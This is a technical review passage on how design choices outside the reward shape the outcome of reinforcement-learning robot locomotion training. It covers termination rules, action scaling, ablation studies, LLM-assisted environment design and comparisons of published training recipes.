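The Unitree B1, a large four-legged robot, has motors that can deliver about 140 newton metres in either direction. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) scales actions so that an action of 1 corresponds to 30 newton metres, a choice meant to make exploration easier. If the program also clipped actions at 1, this scaling would rule out most of the robot's strength.

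Researchers can also omit an observation for different reasons. The B1 policy doesn't receive the robot's forward speed because the researchers wanted to avoid the separate software that robots normally use to estimate it. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) removes forward and turning speeds from one policy's observations to make it focus on more natural motion, so the omission expresses a preference about style. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* gives joint angles relative to the standing pose and says this encourages the policy to stay near that pose. But subtracting a constant removes no information, so any such effect must come from how the network learns.

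Some limits come from the simulator. With an ordinary PD controller that updates every h seconds, Jammot and Özdil show that the damping must stay below

2 × (inertia the joint moves) / h

or the simulated joint starts to shake. For their test joint and a time step of 2 milliseconds, the ceiling is 20 newton metre seconds per radian. Halving the time step would double it, and other ways of calculating the damping avoid it. A designer who lowers the damping for this reason may rule out a behaviour that a real joint could perform.

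A designer can fix gains for several of these reasons at once. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that fixed gains limit how softly a robot can respond and need tuning for each robot and task. It therefore adds stiffness to the policy's actions, so the agent makes some of the choices the designer would otherwise make.

Hardware limits can appear in the reward, too. Menlo's reward allows the ankles only small departures from their reference pose, because the real ankles can't move far. It also penalises foot forces above about 350 newtons, partly to protect the robot.

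Menlo reports that getting Asimov to walk reliably outside simulation depended less on reward design than on modelling the motors, matching the timing of the observations, and using only observations available on the real robot. The company publishes no experiment comparing these factors, and its claim is about whether a gait works on hardware, not which gait the agent learns. Asimov's reward still has 13 terms, including one for time in the air that discourages shuffling.

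## What happens when the designers' choices are removed

Menlo claimed that motor modelling mattered more than reward design but reported no experiment comparing the two. Researchers usually compare parts of a system by ablation, which means removing one part, training again and measuring how far the score drops. Park and colleagues ran ablations on three simulated robots from IsaacGymEnvs: a humanoid, the four-legged Anymal, and the Allegro hand, which holds and turns an object. Each time, they replaced one engineered part of the environment with an "unshaped" version and left the rest as the designers wrote it.

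### Seventeen removals on three robots

As before, an "unshaped" environment uses the true objective as the reward, raw torques as actions and the simulator's entire state as observations. Every episode starts from the same default pose, has the same goal and ends only at a time limit.

| Part replaced | Humanoid | AllegroHand | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,554 | 38,777 | −45 |
| Reward | 5,237 | 0 | −2,789 |
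| Actions | 67 | 21,530 | −2,499 |
| Observations | 0 | 2,114 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 705 | 0 | −43 |
| Starting states | 5,735 | 0 | −17 |
| Goals | – | 141,155 | −2,516 |

Park and colleagues tested every policy the same way, in an environment with all its parts unshaped, so that no policy could score well only because its own environment was easy. But a policy trained on PD targets can't run without its controller, so they presumably fixed the reward, the starting state and the end of the episode, and kept each policy's own observations and actions. Scores are comparable within a column but not between robots. They give one number per cell and don't report the number of training runs or the spread between them.

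Fourteen of the 17 replacements lowered the score. On the humanoid, using the plain reward lowered the score by 31%, compared with 91% for removing early termination, 99% for using unshaped actions and 100% for using unshaped observations. The engineered reward was therefore one of the parts that mattered least to this robot's performance. The hand, however, learned nothing without its engineered reward.

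Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improves training in all three tasks, but their Anymal scored −43 without it and −45 with it. That difference is tiny beside the 2,500 or so that Anymal lost in other rows. Anymal's PD targets may be the reason, since they hold the robot near its standing pose, where it would seldom fall and trigger termination. If so, early termination could still matter for an Anymal controlled by raw torques.

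### What some of the rows can and can't mean

The simulator's full state contains nearly everything the designers used to compute the shaped observations (Anymal's also include its previous action), so the best possible policy should be about as good with either one as input. The humanoid's score of 0 in the observation row therefore means that the agent failed to find a good policy, not that the raw state lacked information it needed.

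The humanoid's action row is harder to interpret. Its shaped actions were already torques multiplied by a scale, so the unshaped version removed only the multiplication. An untrained network's near-zero torques would barely move a humanoid. If the program clips the outputs at 1, the robot is too weak to stand, however long it trains. Without clipping, the policy can still command any torque, but it has to learn to output much larger numbers. A score of 67 is consistent with either case.

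Removing early termination probably made the hand's training data worse. Holding on is the best behaviour with or without the rule, because the agent gets no more reward once it drops the object. But without the rule, an untrained hand drops the object and spends the rest of the episode empty, so most of the data the agent learns from is useless.

When the hand trained on a single goal, its score rose to 3.6 times the original. Park and colleagues define the test environment as having a single goal, so a hand that trained on that goal alone had an advantage over one that trained on many. The designers' version, with its varied goals, requires a broader skill. Anymal's score collapsed when it trained on a single goal, perhaps because it no longer had easier commands to practise on first.

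### The Hopper without its termination rule

In a more careful study of one termination rule, Voelcker and colleagues asked why algorithms that do well on Gym's Hopper do badly on the Control Suite's. Early termination was an obvious possible cause because only Gym's version has it, so they added a third version, Gym's Hopper with early termination switched off.

They trained three algorithms on each version, with 30 random seeds. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a policy directly from experience. MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts how the environment will respond.

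| Algorithm | Gym Hopper | Gym Hopper, no termination | Control Suite Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves it | Similar | Struggles |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | Similar | No reward |
| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggles | No reward |

With early termination turned off, ALM and SAC did about as well on Gym's Hopper as before. If the lack of early termination were the main reason ALM failed on the Control Suite, ALM should have failed on this Hopper too. Termination therefore can't explain most of the gap for these two algorithms. It may explain some of it for MBPO, possibly because without the rule MBPO's model also has to predict how a fallen Hopper moves on the floor, but Voelcker and colleagues did not investigate this.

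The Control Suite's Hopper also has an extra joint, a random starting pose and a different reward, and the study did not vary these separately. The choice of algorithms matters too, because the papers that introduced all three used Gym's Hopper, and Voelcker and colleagues kept the same settings throughout. Some retuning did not produce good results from MBPO or ALM on the Control Suite.

Turning off the termination rule may also have left much of the posture requirement in place. According to its documentation, Gymnasium's Hopper earns its survival bonus only while its torso is within the limits on height and angle. If the modified Hopper kept that condition, it still lost 1 point a step by lying down, plus any reward it lost by moving more slowly. The limits would then be in both the termination rule and the reward, so removing them from one would leave them in the other.

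This result doesn't contradict the humanoid's 91% drop, because the two studies used different bodies, rewards and algorithms (Park and colleagues trained with PPO). Together, they show that the importance of a termination rule can't be judged from the rule alone.

### Scores on tasks that never terminate

No locomotion task in the DeepMind Control Suite ends when the robot falls, so scores on the suite show how well algorithms now cope without early termination. *WIMLE* (2026) introduces an algorithm of the same name and compares it with seven others on the suite's hardest bodies, the humanoid (21 controls) and the dog (38 controls). The table shows six of the eight algorithms. Each figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, and the maximum score is 1.

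| Algorithm | After 100,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| SAC | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.014 | 0.527 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.082 | 0.808 |
| BRO | 0.086 | 0.864 |
| WIMLE | 0.140 | 0.897 |

The task is the same in every row, so the algorithm accounts for the whole range from 0.01 to 0.90. SAC, from 2018, makes almost no progress in a million steps, while WIMLE and four other newer algorithms reach at least 0.77. WIMLE's developers made this comparison, which is a reason for caution about its lead over BRO but hardly about the gap between those two algorithms and SAC.

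*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports a similar spread in scores on the dog alone. One algorithm averaged 172 out of 1,000 on the walking task over ten repetitions, and another averaged 887. The first algorithm did much better at running with simpler bodies, scoring 819 as a cheetah and 736 as a two-legged walker. *WarpSAC* (August 2026) still used the humanoid and the dog as the suite's hard tasks.

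So better algorithms have largely removed the need for early termination as a learning aid on these tasks. This is less certain for the Hopper task. The recent algorithms that Voelcker and colleagues knew of in 2024 reached at most about 500 of its 1,000 points, and neither *WarpSAC* nor *Distributional Active Inference* includes the Hopper.

These scores don't show that a reward for speed is enough to keep a robot upright, because the Control Suite puts its posture requirement in the reward instead of a termination rule, as with the height term in its Hopper task. A dog that learns to run there without a termination rule still has a reward that discourages running on its stomach. An equivalent test for Heess and colleagues' humanoid would use one of the newer algorithms and no termination rule, but keep the humanoid's reward, which has no height term. None of the 2026 results comes from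 such a test.

### Why the effects of single removals don't add up

The five drops in the humanoid's score in the ablation table sum to 26,026 points, more than three times its full score of 7,554, so they can't be shares of the credit. The sum is this large because removing any one of several parts eliminated most of the score. An ablation that starts from a complete design shows only what each part contributes when all the others are present.

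Parts of a design can also be useless or harmful on their own but valuable together. Suppose an environment scores 10 as it stands, 5 if the designer changes only the actions or only the observations, and 90 if the designer changes both. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 10.

Park and colleagues tried a search that improved one part at a time, first the observations, then the actions, then the reward, and repeated the cycle until no change helped. In all three environments, this search could get stuck in such traps. An engineer with a new task would be worse off, because there would be no finished human design to choose for each part.

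Eureka's scores on Anymal suggest a similar difficulty. Eureka had GPT-4 write 16 candidate reward functions in each of five rounds and included the best from each round in the next prompt. The score falls from 1 towards 0 as the robot's velocity gets further from the commanded velocity.

| Parts that Eureka designed | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
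| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| None (human design) | 0.973 |

Eureka could have reproduced the human-designed observations and combined them with the reward that scored 0.986, so that score was still possible when Eureka had more to design. The extra choices only made the score harder to find, and Eureka didn't reach it in 80 attempts.

### Later attempts to design several parts together

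*Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a survey by Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022), listed environments among the things to automate, alongside algorithms and their settings. Much of the work with language models has nevertheless focused on the reward. For example, *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) presents a faster way to search for reward functions and tests it on nine IsaacGym environments.

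In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) tried the combination that Eureka had failed with. Their program, LIMEN, prompts Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write one function that computes the observations and another that computes the reward. It trains PPO agents with these functions, measures how often the agents succeed, and prompts the model for an improved version. This cycle runs for 30 rounds. LIMEN also keeps a varied archive of earlier designs so that the search doesn't keep refining a single idea.

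They compared this joint search with searches that changed only the observations or only the reward, on three grid-world puzzles and two robot tasks. The final tests used ten new training runs per design. On the medium puzzle, the joint design succeeded 99% of the time and the reward-only design 19%, though a later passage in the paper gives 2%. The puzzle's default observations didn't explicitly include how objects related to one another, and a better reward couldn't make up for that. On a task where a Panda robot arm follows a moving target, the observation-only design had a 0% success rate.

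The joint search was the only one that never failed completely on a task, but it wasn't always best. On the Panda task it reached 45%, compared with 70% for the reward-only search. As with Eureka, the larger search missed a better design that it could have found. Jaswal and colleagues suspect the language model makes the observations too complicated, since it wrote 174 features for the easiest puzzle.

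Feedback from training mattered more than the model's first ideas. Thirty designs written without feedback averaged 10.9% on the Panda task, while the best LIMEN design scored 67% during the search. The 67% was inflated because LIMEN picked the highest of 30 noisy scores, and the same design scored only 45% in the final tests. The search was also unreliable on the hardest puzzle, where two of five runs found a strong design and the other three stayed below 10%.

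*Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) has Claude Sonnet 3.7 redesign the observations, actions and reward, in that order, before it tunes the learning algorithm. Each request includes the parts already written so that the model can fit them together. Redesigning the environment improved results for 83% of the combinations of task and algorithm. The largest gain was on the four-legged Ant with TD3, where the score rose from 3,854 to 5,981. A published benchmark for the same software gives a starting score of 4,823, and against that the gain would be 24% instead of 55%. PPO gained nothing on the Hopper, whose environment people had refined for years.

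Neither LIMEN nor *Agent²* changes the termination rule or the starting states. *ENPIRE* (2026) automates resets on real robots, where the objects have to be put back after every attempt. Coding agents write programs that find the objects, plan the robot's movements and retry after failures. The agents also design rewards.

The broadest joint search of design choices was for electricity grid control. In *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, Wolgast and Nieße (2025) trained agents to set generators and storage at low cost without overloading the network. They treated 15 features of the environment as settings for a standard optimiser to choose. These covered the reward, observations, actions, episode length and the mix of grid states in the training data, which acts as a reset distribution. Episodes longer than one step did so badly in early tests that Wolgast and Nieße fixed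 the length at one step, which left 14 settings to search.

After trying 100 designs, with three training runs each, the search had matched or beaten a careful manual design on all five problems. This suggests that a joint search can work when the options are a modest list of numbers and switches, which is a much smaller space than all possible programs. Wolgast and Nieße also warn that the search may fit an environment to one learning algorithm. For example, an environment adapted to PPO's weaknesses may contain choices that a better algorithm wouldn't need.

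### Telling a changed goal from a failed search

A drop in score after an ablation can have two causes. The designer's choice may have been part of the goal, so that without it the agent learns to do something else well. Or the goal may be unchanged while the agent fails to find a good policy. Let A be the policy trained with the choice, B the policy trained without it, and B* the best possible policy for B's training objective. If J is the test score, then

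J(A) − J(B) = [J(A) − J(B*)] + [J(B*) − J(B)]

The first bracket is the difference due to the changed goal, and the second is the difference due to failed search. If A also falls short of its own best, the first bracket understates the effect of the changed goal. An ablation measures only the left-hand side, which for the humanoid without early termination is 7,554 − 705 = 6,849. Failed search accounts for 6,695 of those points if B* would score 7,400, but only 95 if B* would score 800.

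Park and colleagues' common test scores agents on the true objective, not on the reward they trained on. It therefore can't show whether the humanoid that scored 705 failed to earn its training reward or found a way to collect it while on the floor.

A better experiment would be to train several policies with the termination rule and several without it, then score every policy on the training reward both with and without the rule. The earlier example of a robot rewarded for speed, with γ = 0.99, shows what the results could look like.

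| Behaviour | Return if a fall ends the episode | Return if the episode continues |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at speed 1 forever | 100 | 100 |
| Lunge for ten steps, fall, crawl at 0.8 | 38.2 | 110.6 |
| Walk for ten steps, fall, lie still | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Suppose the agents trained with the rule learn to walk. If those trained without it lunge and crawl, the rule changed the goal, because crawling gets more reward than walking once the rule is removed. If they instead fall and lie still, their search failed, because another policy would get ten times as much reward even without the rule.

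If the agents in these runs don't find a good crawl, that wouldn't prove that walking is the best behaviour without the rule, since a good crawl might still exist. The next step would be to keep training the walkers with the rule switched off. If they start to crawl and their return rises, the rule was preventing a behaviour that earns more reward. If they keep walking, the rule may have been needed only at the start of training. But they might also keep walking because further training failed to find a better crawl, so some runs should start from a policy that already crawls well.

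The same method can test other choices, such as PD targets. Researchers could train a torque policy to copy the torques that the PD controller produces, then let it keep learning. If it keeps the gait, that gait was already available with raw torques, and the PD targets only made it easier to find.

Some earlier experiments did part of this. Peng and colleagues' backflip tests and Abdolhosseini's gradual torque limits suggest that the search failed, while the *SoloParkour* camera policy trained without terminations suggests that the goal changed. Scoring the existing policies for the IsaacGymEnvs robots on their training reward, with and without the rule, would need no new training.

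## How much recent robot training recipes specify outside the reward

An ablation shows what one part of a training environment contributes, but it takes many training runs, whereas we can count what the designers specified without training anything. If recipes with short rewards come with long lists of limits, starting states and curricula, then calling the reward "simple" understates the work behind the recipe. The result depends on what we count, though, and every obvious measure leaves something out.

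### What to count

Reward terms are the easiest thing to count, but the number depends on how a designer groups them, and one learned term can replace several written ones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning*, trained four-legged and six-legged robots in two stages. On flat ground, the reward had 16 terms, four of which described the gait. On rough ground, a discriminator trained on 9.6 seconds of the robot's own flat-ground movement replaced those four, reducing the count to 13. The reward still included the designers' chosen gait, but through the recorded movement instead of written terms.

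Counting the hand-chosen constants outside the reward catches more, but it treats trivial and important numbers alike. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid 90 centimetres tall to walk, climb and vault over boxes. They list 11 reward terms for walking and 16 rows of randomised quantities. Many of those rows, such as an error of up to a centimetre in the camera's position, describe uncertainty about the robot rather than how it should move. Another constant guards against numerical errors in the simulator by ending the episode if a joint turns faster than 50 radians per second, over five times the motors' top speed of 9.42. A tight limit on body tilt also counts as one constant, but it can rule out a whole family of movements.

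The number of designs researchers tried before the published one is a better measure of effort, but papers rarely report it. The best evidence comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in the field an hour to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to drink before it could eat, and its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true score would have worked as a reward, but participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one whose best policy failed at the task in at least one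 layout of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 reward functions for this task with different discount factors. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Someone who tunes a reward by trial and error is therefore also fitting it to settings outside the reward, which the published formula doesn't show. These results come from one grid world, and participants couldn't change the starting states or the rules for ending an episode, so the study doesn't measure how many trials people usually spend tuning those settings.

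### Four recipes side by side

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged ANYmal to cross stairs and rough ground in under 20 minutes by simulating 4,096 copies of it on one graphics card. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) did something similar for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. They used fewer than ten reward terms and say that humanoid recipes often use more than 20.

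The table compares these two with *LoComposition*, whose energy penalty and probabilistic terminations appeared earlier, and with the walking stage of *Light-Loco-Parkour*. A dash marks a setting that the paper doesn't list.

| | Rudin and colleagues | Seo and colleagues | Kordos and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward terms | 9 | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| Failures that end an episode | Body touches something | Any part except the feet touches the ground | Body or thigh contact, foot force over 300 N, thigh joint past 1.5 rad; five further limits end it with some probability | Torso contact, acceleration over 40 m/s², tilt past 63° (1% chance per step) |
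| Other endings | 20 s time limit | 20 s time limit | 10 s time limit | Time limit, leaving the terrain, joint speed over 50 rad/s |
| Starts and commands | Centre of a terrain tile, random speed and heading | New speed every 10 s, 20% of them zero | Forward speed from −0.3 to 1.6 m/s | Any heading, joints up to 0.1 rad from the default |
| Actions | PD targets | PD targets, bounded by each joint's range | PD targets, scaled by 0.8 | PD targets |
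| Observations | Body velocity, tilt, joints, last action, 108 terrain heights | – | Turning rate, tilt, joints, last action, 143 terrain heights | Last five sets of readings, terrain heights, foot contact |
| Curriculum | Harder terrain after success | Penalties grow as episodes get longer | Harder terrain; energy penalty grows | Ten terrain levels |
| Randomised physics | Friction, pushes | Friction, masses, controller gains, delays, pushes | Friction | Friction, masses, motor properties, pushes |
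| Real robot | Stairs and obstacles | Walking on both humanoids | 19 successes in 20 attempts | Stairs, stepping stones, a plank bridge |

The number of reward terms hasn't fallen steadily since 2021. Seo and colleagues' reward is short for a humanoid, but it has as many terms as Rudin and colleagues' if we count linear and angular velocity as two terms and the foot placement penalties as two more. *LoComposition* is the only recipe here with a much shorter reward.

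Rudin and colleagues' reward contains 11 hand-chosen numbers: nine weights, a tolerance for speed errors and a target time for each foot in the air. Their termination rule has no numerical threshold. *LoComposition*, by Kordos and colleagues, has only four numbers in its reward, counting a shared tolerance once and leaving out the curriculum, but its termination rules add eight more. By this count, the two recipes specify about the same amount, with two-thirds of *LoComposition*'s 12 numbers outside the reward.

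### Preferences about gait

Rudin and colleagues say their rewards do not encourage particular gaits, though one term encourages longer steps, which they included partly because the result looks better. Their robot always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or carried its body too high or too low, and they had to tune the reward weights before they could use a policy on the real robot. When they applied the recipe to the two-legged robot Cassie, it walked only after they added a reward for standing on one foot.

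Kordos and colleagues removed such preferences about footfall, with an energy penalty in place, and tested whether their robot needed them. The robot did worse when they put back constraints on time in the air and the number of feet on the ground. The average terrain level it reached fell from 3.11 to 2.65, and its cost of transport rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

The robot still needed some incentive to move calmly. A policy trained without the energy penalty or the gait constraints learned to bound, and it reached a higher terrain level in simulation, 3.72. On the real robot, it failed all five attempts at a course with two platforms and a downward ramp, while the policy with the energy penalty succeeded in four out of five. Kordos and colleagues suggest that the bounding robot was more sensitive to timing errors because it spent about a quarter of its time in the air. When they delayed commands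 by 20 milliseconds in simulation, the speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second for the bounding robot and from 0.19 to 0.26 for the trotting robot. The energy penalty therefore served a purpose for which designers had previously used several gait terms.

Seo and colleagues say they don't aim to enforce a particular style, and they dropped many of the detailed posture terms found in other humanoid rewards. Their reward still includes terms for an upright torso, parallel feet, a certain foot height and joints near a default pose. They encourage a symmetrical walk through the training data instead of the reward, using symmetry augmentation, which trains the policy on mirror images of its experience. They don't compare their reward with a 20-term one, so we can't tell whether the missing terms were unnecessary or whether a designer with stricter requirements would restore some of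 them.

### Limits that moved into terminations

*LoComposition* ends an episode with some probability when the robot exceeds any of five limits: torque of 20 newton metres, joint speed of 25 radians per second, joint acceleration of 800 radians per second squared, a rate of change of commands of 80, and body tilt of 0.1 radians. Li, Wu and colleagues instead put their limits on torque, joint speed and contact force in the reward, each with its own weight.

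In simulation, Kordos and colleagues compared their *LoComposition* recipe with a reward in the style of Rudin and colleagues. Both robots crossed terrain of similar difficulty, but the *LoComposition* robot had a cost of transport of 0.28, compared with 0.64 for the other robot. It broke the most frequently violated limit on 0.5% of steps, compared with 13.3%. The comparison of violations favours *LoComposition* because only its robot trained with those exact limits. Kordos and colleagues argue that it is still useful, since a real robot has to respect its limits however it was trained.

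*LoComposition* classes all five limits as operational, but the tilt limit is hard to justify as a property of the hardware. It is 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, and the test ramp has a slope of 25%, or about 14 degrees, so a robot standing parallel to the ramp would be well over the limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues used the same value in the original Constraints as Terminations recipe and classed it as style. So *LoComposition*'s reward is shorter partly because the paper lists a preference about posture with the motor limits instead.

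Chen and colleagues kept their preferences in the reward. They describe the policy's two aims as following commands and avoiding termination, and they penalise behaviour that leads to termination. A robot that hits its torso is therefore penalised for the contact and also loses all later reward. Only three of their six termination rules take away future reward, because the other three count as truncations.

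Their rule for falling over is unusually lenient. A robot that tilts past 63 degrees has a 1% chance of termination on each step, which gives it an average of two seconds to recover. With γ = 0.99, this roughly halves the value of staying tilted. At any time, a random 10% of the simulated robots are also exempt from the rules on torso contact and sudden acceleration, so they can gather experience after an impact.

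Robots tended to stop in front of stepping stones and narrow beams to avoid falling, so Chen and colleagues added a reward bonus of 1.5 for moving forward at 30% to 150% of the commanded speed. A designer's choices outside the reward can therefore make extra reward terms necessary.

A later stage of the same recipe teaches the robot when to stop walking and start climbing or vaulting. Training includes a hand-written switch between these skills, although the finished policy has none and Chen and colleagues say the transitions emerge from reward. Part of the reward measures how closely the robot's movement resembles recorded examples, and those examples change from walking to the relevant skill at a trigger position near the obstacle. Some episodes also start on the far side of the obstacle, where the robot immediately earns the reward for having crossed it. Chen and colleagues had found that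 a hand-shaped reward for choosing the right skill made the robot commit too early or not at all, so they replaced it with recorded motion and chosen starting states, which still reflect a good deal of the designers' intent.

### What faster training made unnecessary

Fast simulation shortens each trial, so a short recipe may have taken many trials to reach. Rudin and colleagues say they used their fast setup to train many times, simplify the design and keep only the essential parts. Seo and colleagues give quick tuning as a main reason for wanting few reward terms. Neither paper reports how many versions came before the published one.

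Seo and colleagues limit each joint's PD target using the gap between the joint's default angle and its physical limit, which reduced the need to tune the action range by hand. For example, a joint that rests at 0.3 radians and can reach 1.5 gets a bound of 1.2. Once they had stabilised the rest of the training, the robots also learned without any bounds, which is the clearest case of an algorithm removing the need for a design choice. They kept the bounds because other robots might need them, but recommend removing them if they leave a robot with too little torque.

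Their learning algorithms are a weaker explanation for the short reward. They say the same terms also work with PPO, although PPO learned more slowly and did poorly when the simulation pushed the robot every one to three seconds. *LoComposition* uses PPO, as Rudin and colleagues did, so a new learning algorithm can't explain why its reward has six fewer terms.

Seo and colleagues did choose other settings that affect the objective. They found that a discount factor of 0.97 helped with walking, while 0.99 was better for copying recorded dances. With a survival bonus of b per step, a fall loses the robot about 33b in discounted future bonuses at 0.97 and 100b at 0.99. Their penalties also become stronger as episodes get longer. Because falls end episodes, the termination rule helps determine how soon the full penalties for jerky commands and poor posture apply.

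### Are physical limits easier to set than reward weights?

Kordos and colleagues argue for moving limits out of the reward because a designer can then state them directly. A limit of 20 newton metres means the same thing whatever else the robot is trying to do. Rudin and colleagues instead penalise torque within the reward, multiplying the sum of the squared torques by 0.00002, a weight that means little without the other eight. If one motor's torque rises from 20 to 40 newton metres, the robot loses 0.024 points, compared with the 1 point it earns for perfect tracking of linear velocity. A designer who wants to prevent such torques has to find a suitable weight by experiment.

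Physical limits should also be easier to carry over to another robot. Kordos and colleagues trained two more four-legged robots in simulation, Boston Dynamics' Spot and the ANYmal C. They took the limits from each robot's actuators and scaled the energy weight in proportion to body mass. Both robots learned an efficient trot, with costs of transport of 0.29 and 0.33, close to the original robot's 0.28. They broke their limits somewhat more often than the original robot did, on up to 1.5% of steps.

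Reward weights can also transfer, at least between similar robots. Rudin and colleagues reused theirs unchanged on an older ANYmal and on one carrying an arm that added 20% to its weight. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalties. Simple scaling wouldn't have suggested this reduction, because if the torques fall to a quarter, their squares fall to a sixteenth, and the penalty is already much weaker relative to the reward for speed.

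*LoComposition* was also less sensitive to changes outside the reward. The Rudin-style reward failed to produce walking when Kordos and colleagues used it with their own action scale of 0.8. When they ran their own recipe with the Rudin-style action scale of 0.25 and PPO settings, the terrain level changed by less than 1%.

Kordos and colleagues' direct test of penalties against constraints is less convincing. Only one of their three penalty weights gave a stable trot, but each weight was applied to violations in different units. A torque one newton metre over its limit of 20 counted the same as an acceleration one radian per second squared over its limit of 800. The constraint version avoids this problem by rescaling each violation. They didn't test penalties scaled in the same way, which might have needed less tuning.

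A limit in physical units does not necessarily come from the robot's hardware. *LoComposition*'s limits on joint acceleration, changes in command and tilt match those Chane-Sane and colleagues used for Solo-12, a different robot. Reusing them saved effort, but designers can reuse reward weights too. Kordos and colleagues still had to choose their energy weight by experiment. The robot learned to walk at every value they tried, so they picked the strongest penalty that still let it cross difficult terrain.

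The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the designers' claim, that motor limits are easier to state and transfer as constraints than as weighted penalties. It doesn't show how much total effort constraints save. To measure that, two teams could start with the same new robot and hardware requirements, one using constraints and the other scaled penalties, and log every training run until each had a policy that passed the same tests on the real robot.
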